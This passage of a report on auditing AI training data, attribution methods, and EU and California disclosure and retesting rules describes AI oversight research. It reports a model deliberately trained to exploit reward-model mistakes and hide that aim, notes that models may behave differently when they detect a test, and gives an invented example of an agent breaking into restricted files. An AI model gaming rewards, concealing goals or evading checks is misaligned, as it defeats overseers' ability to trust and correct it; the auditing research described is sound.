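where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If half the candidates were training texts, the same test would be right about 95% of the time. With Ke and colleagues' average rates on MIMIR and 1% of candidates used, a positive result would be right only about 3% of the time. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly found that LiRA's positive results became much less reliable under realistic conditions, including rarer training examples. It recommends using the scores to rank texts for further checks.

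When an author sues over the use of a book, the false positive rate of a membership inference test is in doubt. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can measure this rate for a large commercial model. The author would need to know how the test behaves when the model has not trained on the book, but doesn't know what is in the training data and cannot retrain the model without the book. Running the test on similar books is a poor substitute, as WikiMIA shows.

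Zhang and colleagues accept better-designed evidence, including extraction of a long passage. Another option is a canary, a distinctive string that an author places in a document before anyone collects it. An author could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one and keep the rest secret. If the developer never used the document, the published string has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss, so anyone can calculate the false positive rate. Canaries cannot help with work already published without one, and a filter might remove a random string.

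### Testing a whole collection

Someone with thousands of texts can combine many weak signals about whether a model was trained on them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compares a collection the developer may have used with similar texts the developer cannot have used, such as unpublished drafts. It scores every text with several membership tests and checks whether, overall, the first group scores as more likely to have been in the training data.

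Suppose training shifts the scores by a tenth of their standard deviation. A shift that small is undetectable in a single text, but with 2,000 texts in each group, the difference between the averages would be about 3.2 times its standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce.

Pooling also magnifies any other difference between the groups. If the unpublished drafts are slightly rougher than the published work, the model will predict them less accurately, and the test may wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the published work. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found such false positives with blog posts that the model had not trained on.

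Most people don't have thousands of suitable drafts, so the same paper uses a model to generate comparison texts. The method compares the real endings of texts with synthetic ones. Machine-written endings can differ from human ones, so the method has to correct for this. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), which studies such methods for finding leaked test questions, stresses that the original test's result is meaningless unless the comparison texts were not used in training and come from the same kind of material.

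### Which documents caused this output?

Knowing that a developer used a document doesn't show what it contributed. Training data attribution tries to estimate which training documents caused a given output. The most direct way is to train the model again without a document and see what changes, but repeating pretraining for every document is impossible. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. The influence of a training document *z* is

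−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- θ stands for the model's trained weights.
- f(θ) is the quantity the auditor wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Its gradient, ∇f(θ), lists how much that quantity would change if each weight rose slightly.
- L(z) is the model's loss on the document, and ∇L(z) is the same kind of list for that loss.
- H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
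- The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.

Counting the document more heavily in training would move the model's weights in the direction −∇L(z), which lowers the loss on that document. The inverse Hessian adjusts this movement for how sharply each change would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) then converts the change in weights into a change in the answer. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

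A model with one weight shows how this works and why the result is approximate. Suppose the model always outputs θ, and its loss on an example with target *t* is (θ − *t*)²/2. Nine examples have a target of 1 and one has a target of 11, so training sets θ to their average, 2. For the unusual example, ∇L is 2 − 11, or −9. Both H and ∇f are 1, which makes the influence 9. Removing the example cuts its share of the average loss from 1/10 to zero, so the formula predicts that the output will fall by 0.9, to 1.1. Retraining without the example would give 1. The estimate is slightly off because the formula assumes a very small change in that share.

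For a model with eight billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, making it too large to store or invert. Researchers therefore approximate it, for example by treating each layer as independent of the others, and add a small constant to keep the calculation stable. They can also compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. *TRAK* (2023) describes one such method and tests it on a language model fine-tuned on short articles. The test checks whether the method can find the articles that stated selected facts, all of which the model knew only after fine-tuning.

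That test is reasonable, but an article that states a fact may not be where the model learned it. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss could fall no further, whereas developers usually stop earlier and then switch to other kinds of training. Liu and colleagues, the developers of OLMoTrace, consider influence functions impractical for trillions of tokens. An auditor could first use text search to find a few thousand candidates, but would miss any influential document that looked unrelated.

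Even a correct list of the training documents that led to a behaviour may not explain it. In the experiments on subliminal learning, a model learned to prefer owls from lists of numbers that a reader would not have connected to owls.

### Ranking likely sources with DataDignity

Some researchers have tried the easier task of finding documents that support an answer. In May 2026, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier tested this in *DataDignity* with 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and ideas. They trained nine open models on the articles and rewritten versions of them, then asked the models questions about the content. Since the facts were made up, the researchers knew which article each answer should have come from.

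The researchers also made decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answers. A method that matches only topics would rank these decoys highly. They trained their own ranking method to tell the decoys from real sources, using both the text and the language model's internal activity, and tested it on articles it had not been trained on.

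The table shows how often a correct source was among the top ten results, averaged over the nine models.

| How the researchers asked the question | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| With many words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

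The comparison is fair to text search because the researchers used the best of 11 search methods for each model and type of question. The ranker still fails most of the time on indirect questions, which are common in real conversations. It also searched only a few thousand invented articles and their variants, not billions of pages that repeat the same facts. Li and colleagues say that a high rank does not prove cause. An auditor could use the method to choose ten documents to read, but not to decide which author deserves payment or blame.

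### Training a model to name its sources

In *DebugLM* (March 2026), Mo, Liu and colleagues trained models to label their own answers. They gave each training dataset a tag and trained the model on two forms of every example. One is an ordinary question and answer, and the other starts with a debugging marker and ends with the dataset's tag. The trained model answers users normally but adds a tag when a developer includes the marker.

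The researchers used five datasets on subjects including invented authors, medical advice and common misconceptions. The model named the correct dataset for 95.9% of new questions when built from Llama 3 and 95.7% when built from Qwen 3. A developer could also name a dataset in the prompt and have the model refuse questions related to it. This worked almost every time and rarely affected answers on other subjects.

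But a separate classifier with about one billion weights identified the dataset slightly more often than DebugLM, scoring 98.0% and 98.6%. It had no access to the main model's weights, so it could only recognise what kind of text each dataset contained. DebugLM may be doing much the same. If someone asks about an illness, the medical dataset is a good guess even if the model learned the answer elsewhere.

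Mo and colleagues argue that DebugLM does more than recognise style. When they turned questions into multiple choice with only a single letter as the answer, it still usually named the right dataset, while methods that matched the output to the training data did badly. It also scored 100% on rewritten questions that combined facts from separate examples. In both cases, however, the question was still in the model's input, so the model could recognise its subject. A more convincing test would use two datasets that cover the same questions but give different answers.

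The method is most practical for a developer who wants to know which of several known datasets to inspect. It can't help with a finished model, because the tags have to be part of training. The researchers have tested it with up to 199 tags in one dataset, but it is unclear whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. Someone could also deliberately train a model to give false tags.

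### What has the model become?

Auditors can also study the finished model without tracing each behaviour to its source. In behavioural tests, they give the model many prompts and look for patterns in its answers. These tests are inexpensive and need no special access. However, they can miss a behaviour that appears only after an unusual trigger, and a model may act differently if it detects a test.

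Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into features, only a few of which are active at once. They read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents. A feature that responds to deception might help them decide where to look for a problem, but its activation doesn't prove that the model is deceiving anyone, since it could also respond to deception in a detective story.

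To test such methods, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know. Anthropic trained one in 2025. Developers often use reward models to score another model's replies during post-training, and these reward models make systematic mistakes. Anthropic first taught its model about a range of these mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. It had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and it concealed that aim.

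Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

| Type of access | Teams that found the objective |
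|---|---|
| Weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| Conversation only | 0 of 1 |

This fits the idea that deeper access helps, but it is very weak evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas auditors of an ordinary commercial model don't know whether it has a hidden objective or when they have looked long enough.

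Repeating the experiment with people is difficult. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a later article by researchers who also worked on these audits, points out that people cannot play the same game twice once they know the answer. Human auditors also differ in skill, and experts are hard to recruit. The article proposes using AI agents instead. An agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last one, so researchers can measure how often a method succeeds and change the agent's access while keeping everything else the same.

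Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy of the experiment in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so outsiders can now try it too. The release includes the datasets and a model with the same kind of hidden objective. A method that works on this model may still fail on others, because a deliberately planted objective could be easier to detect than one that developed gradually. Once descriptions of the model are on the web, an auditing agent's training data may also include the answer.

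### Comparing two checkpoints

An auditor who has checkpoints from before and after a round of training can look for what changed. The simplest way is to give both the same prompts and study the cases where their answers differ most. Comparing the probabilities they assign to the same text can reveal smaller changes, because a sentence may become much more likely without appearing in every answer.

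Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, studied distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model's answers. They had the trained student solve new problems, then calculated how likely each sentence in its solutions was under the teacher, the student before distillation and the trained student. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long sentences wouldn't look unlikely just because of their length.

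If the teacher gave a sentence an average probability of 0.8 per token, the original student 0.3 and the trained student 0.85, the researchers would attribute the sentence to the teacher. If the teacher and the original student both gave it 0.4 and the trained student still gave it 0.85, they would conclude that training had strengthened something both models could already do. Other sentences came mainly from the original student or were about equally likely in all three models.

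On average, more than 70% of sentences either came from the teacher or belonged to the group that training had strengthened. Sentences from the teacher were especially common near the start of an answer, where the model analysed the problem and planned its approach. In two smaller models, the strengthened sentences were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

The boundaries between these groups depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and a similar probability doesn't prove that the teacher supplied the idea. The method can trace a sentence to a model but not to a document. However, it can reveal changes that a test of final answers would miss, and it doesn't require reference models. For a product like Cursor's Composer, which can change every five hours, a developer could run such comparisons automatically and have people read the sentences whose probabilities changed most.

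### Information outside the weights

Most of these difficulties disappear when the information is in the model's context. An auditor can remove a retrieved page and run the same task again to see how the output changes, whereas influence functions can only estimate the effect of removing training data.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot when the Eiffel Tower opened, 50 times with a certain page in its context and 50 times without it. If the chatbot wrongly answers 1887 in 45 of the runs with the page but only five of the runs without it, the page causes most of the errors. If the wrong date appears just as often without the page, the model probably got it from its weights or from something else in the context. The auditor needs a saved copy of everything the model received, because live search results may change before the second set of runs.

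Auditors can test the effect of a note in an agent's persistent memory by removing it and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. But the agent may have used a false note to write others, in which case removing only the original would make it look harmless. Auditors therefore need to know when the agent wrote each note and what it had read beforehand. They also need to include other agents that use the same memory in the audit.

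The table shows what different people can usually find out. It assumes that the outsider is using a commercial chatbot with private weights, and that the regulator can see the developer's data, models and records.

| Who is asking | Weights | Retrieved text | Persistent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | Can test behaviour and sometimes prove that the developer used a text, through extraction or a canary. Cannot search the private corpus or establish which document caused an answer. | Can read the sources that the product shows and check whether they support the answer. Usually cannot see everything the model read. | Can read and delete their own notes if the product allows it, then ask again. Cannot check memories shared with other users or agents. |
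| A regulator with access | Can search the corpus to see whether a text was used, examine the model's internal activity and compare checkpoints. Can only estimate which documents caused an answer. | Can check the logs to see what the model read, and rerun a task without a page if the developer saved the full context. | Can read the notes and their history, and test the system with and without them. Cannot recover a deleted note unless someone kept a copy. |
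| The developer | Can do everything the regulator can, add source tags before training, and retrain small models without chosen documents. Still cannot trace every answer of a large model to its causes. | Can record every page and test its effect directly, as long as the records are complete. | Can record where each note came from, remove it along with any notes based on it, and measure what changes. |

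## Disclosure rules and retesting after a change

Tests of a finished model reveal little about which documents it was trained on, so the European Union and California now require developers to publish a description of their training data. Both laws mainly concern data that changes a model's weights. Other rules, some voluntary, apply when a developer trains a released model further, gives it new tools or opens it to more people.

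### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The duty covers open models and every stage of training. It began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not enforcement for general-purpose models.

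Developers must fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). How much they must disclose depends on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
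| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawlers' names, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the developer trained on it, and which products it came from |
| Text or media from other AI models | The names of models on the market, and a description of any others |

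The form also asks how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The Commission limited the detail that developers must give, in order to protect trade secrets, and the limits leave large gaps. Developers report the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens and a corpus 5,000 times smaller would both fall into it. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it is large, which means that it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04% of Olmo 3's mix, so a developer who combined public datasets in similar proportions would not have to name those two.

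The list of domains covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes all its web pages from there must name the archive but doesn't have to list any of the websites in it.

Developers don't have to disclose pages that a model only retrieves while it works, unless the model "actively learns" from them. The Commission acknowledges that such pages may strongly influence a model's answers, and invites developers to describe them voluntarily. A note in persistent memory probably doesn't have to be disclosed either, because it changes the system without training the model.

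### What California requires

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, with a few exemptions, such as systems built for national defence. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, lists 12 topics that developers' disclosures must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law counts testing and validation as part of training, so it also covers data used for those purposes.

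Developers have to provide only a "high-level summary". The law does not define that term, has no compliance mechanism of its own and does not mention trade secrets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) pointed out. The state would probably have to sue under its unfair competition law, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

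The first disclosures were broad. OpenAI's covers its systems together and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the start of collection as around 2018. Readers cannot tell from it how the data differed from one model to the next.

### How complete the published summaries are

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for EU summaries of AI training content in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

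Many more summaries have appeared since. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 in early December. According to its preliminary analysis, 46 models need a summary but don't seem to have one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, six earned an A or A+ for transparency, none of them from a leading laboratory. The tracker also grades usefulness, based on how easily people can find, understand and act on the information.

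| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

The researchers grade each summary against up to 242 criteria, scoring each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighting the scores by importance. They treat optional fields as compulsory, so a summary can satisfy the law and still lose marks. A summary can also score well while revealing little. Bria 3.2 earned a B+ and an A, partly because its developer reported using only licensed data, and the form asks very little about such data. The graders cannot compare a summary with a private corpus, so they cannot check whether it is true.

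The summaries' omissions are easier to interpret than their grades. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they had used. Some wording was too vague to commit the company to anything, such as a statement that Microsoft "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

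Naming the snapshots would help authors less than the researchers suggest. An author could rule out a snapshot that did not contain their page, but finding the page there would be only weak evidence that the developer kept it. Finding it in a finished, filtered dataset that the developer had named would be much stronger evidence. Naming that dataset would also make positive results from membership inference more reliable by narrowing down the candidate texts.

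Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the broader Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14. Yet four IBM models are on the Dublin list of missing summaries, so a company can score well overall without having published the document the law requires.

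The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Some went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It will not check whether a developer used a particular book or picture, because the Act rules out assessing summaries work by work.

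### The case for secrecy

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to block AB 2013. It argues that developers spend a great deal of time and money finding good data, and that the law would "eviscerate" the protection of trade secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported. In a later brief, it said that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

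California replies that the law requires factual, high-level information about a product and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the appeal hearing on 18 November. One of them also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November, and the law remains in force.

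xAI's argument is strongest for unusual sources, which a competitor could copy once it knew about them. It is weaker for the rest of a developer's methods. Much of the work on Olmo 3's data went into filtering pages and choosing proportions, and neither law requires a developer to reveal its exact filters or mix.

Secrecy also protects companies from lawsuits, because rights holders cannot easily sue over a source they don't know about. Courts disagree about whether training and memorisation infringe copyright. One stated purpose of the EU summary is to help people enforce their rights, so the risk of lawsuits cannot count as a reason against it. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) argues that the form for the summary already concedes too much. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California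 in the appeal, objects that the companies building these systems should not decide what the public may know about them (*Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*).

### Which changes require a new assessment

A training data summary and a system risk assessment each describe a single point in time. Several rules cover what happens when either goes out of date.

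The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies that sign it have a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers must write a risk report on each of these models and update it when a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The code's examples include further post-training, extra tools and more computing power during use. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the change.

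The leading laboratories also have safety frameworks. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework covers new agents, major new features, the release of weights, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Some earlier frameworks set numerical thresholds for retesting. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for an assessment after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning.

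| Rule | Further training | New tools or wider access | Many small updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | New version if the added data changes its content | Nothing, unless the model learns from what it retrieves | Every six months, or sooner if the new data matters enough |
| California's AB 2013 | New documentation if the system changes materially | The same for a material change in function | No rule for adding small changes together |
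| EU code of practice | New assessment if the change materially undermines the old one | The same | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | New assessment if the old one may no longer cover the risks | The same | Nothing unless the gain is unexpectedly large |

A single small update would therefore rarely trigger anything. A model updated every five hours, the pace Cursor has reported for Composer, would change about 875 times in six months. AB 2013 does not specify which earlier version to compare with, so a developer could treat each update as immaterial even if the updates together transformed the system. A fixed interval avoids this problem, though six months is long given how fast such a model can drift.

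The rules must also define when an updated model counts as a new one. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might call new versions incremental updates to keep the longer deadline of August 2027. The Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if its training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

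That is a very high limit. LaMDA's post-training took about one six-hundredth of the compute of its pretraining, so a company could repeat a round of that relative size about 200 times before reaching the limit. Fine-tuning with far less compute can remove a model's refusals. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, raises a related problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. If models gain abilities while people use them, the compute used before release will be a less reliable guide to what they can do.

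### Proposals for systems that keep changing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in an article that safety evaluations expire once models learn during use. It lists several remedies and says that none is fully developed.

To turn the drift limit described earlier into a rule, a regulator would have to choose a measure, a reference version and a consequence. For example, a developer might have to keep its model's refusal rate on a secret set of requests within two percentage points of the tested version's, and return to the last version that met the limit if a change breaches it.

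Update logs would record what a model learned from use and when. They would be more useful if they also covered changes to tools, permissions and memory, since those can change behaviour without changing the weights. Logs could help settle who was responsible for a harm, though they would not prevent it by themselves. Wilf-Townsend imagines a model whose developer has trained it not to discriminate. A software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then teaches it to discriminate against clients. Investigators could use dated checkpoints and test results to find the stage at which this began. They would still have to decide whether to blame the agent, who caused the change but may not have been able to detect it.

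Test results could also expire, for example after 90 days or when the developer adds a tool, whichever comes first. This would make sense even for frozen models, because people keep finding better ways to use them, such as the settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and forums for such discoveries and use them to decide when to retest.

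Continuing access would let auditors examine the current weights, the data behind each update and the way the system learns, instead of inspecting it only once before release. The EU code already asks developers to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models after release. Deeper access raises a privacy problem because the update data may include users' conversations. If every user had a separately trained copy, auditors who monitored the copies would come close to monitoring the users themselves.

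Another approach is to regulate companies' procedures instead of individual models. Goemans and colleagues see this as a foundation for other rules, since a company could be required to review any major new tool or scaffold. Wilf-Townsend warned in 2025 that such rules could become less effective if the important changes happen after a model is out of the company's control. Which view is right depends on the system. Cursor decides what Composer learns and when to release it, so rules for Cursor could work well. Company rules would do much less for a model that people train on their own computers.

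### Testing changes separately

Retesting can show that a system has become more dangerous without showing why, because product releases often change several things at once. Such releases don't meet Blake Lemoine's standard of changing a single variable.

Suppose a company gives a research agent new training data, live web access and frequent updates from user feedback. The new data includes technical reports on weaknesses in online databases. The company tests each version on 1,000 tasks and counts how often the agent gets into restricted files. These figures are invented.

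| New data | Web access | Frequent updates | Break-ins per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 40 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 41 |

A before-and-after test uses only the first and last rows. It shows a serious problem but not its cause, so the company might blame the frequent updates and turn them off, which would help very little.

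Testing each change alone takes the first four rows. They suggest that all three changes are almost harmless and, if the effects simply add up, that the full system should break in about once. The real figure is 41 because the data and web access interact. Without the web the agent cannot reach a database, and without the reports it seldom knows how to get past a restriction. The size of this interaction is

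both − data alone − web alone + neither = 40 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 39

Interactions also occur in real systems. For example, the image-cropping tool mentioned earlier raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on biology figures by 7.5 points more than it raised Claude Opus 4.5's.

Testing every combination of three changes takes 2³ = 8 configurations. Starting with the full system and removing one change at a time takes only four. Here, removing the updates leaves 40 break-ins, while removing either the data or the web access nearly eliminates them, so the company would learn that it needs to separate those two. This method fails when either of two changes could cause the harm alone, because removing one leaves the other in place. Starting with none of the changes and adding each one alone would catch that case. For three changes, the two methods together cover all eight combinations. For ten, they take 22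 configurations instead of 1,024, but they can miss harm caused by a particular pair of changes if other changes suppress it.

Some of the eight configurations take more resources to test than others. Turning off web access takes almost none, because it is a setting in the scaffold. Testing the data requires two checkpoints trained from the same starting point. The one without the new data should receive an equal amount of other text, or the company will confuse the effect of the new data with the effect of more training. Ideally, it would train each version more than once, since chance also affects the result.

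Frequent updates are the hardest part to test because their effects take time to appear. The company would need four trials, one for each combination of data and web access, with similar users assigned at random. It should then test all eight versions on the same tasks and, for those that use the web, the same saved pages.

If each test task costs $2, the before-and-after comparison costs $4,000 and testing all eight configurations costs $16,000, not counting training and the live trials. Companies could afford that for automated tests, but few could repeat months of work by outside experts eight times. Companies could instead run the automated tests on every configuration and reserve the experts for the full system and any other configuration that looks suspicious. Testing smaller models first would save more money, but it could miss interactions that appear only in a model capable enough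 to use the new tool well.

A company could also release the changes a few weeks apart. Its users and the web would change during those weeks too, so it would need to keep a random group of users on the previous version for comparison.
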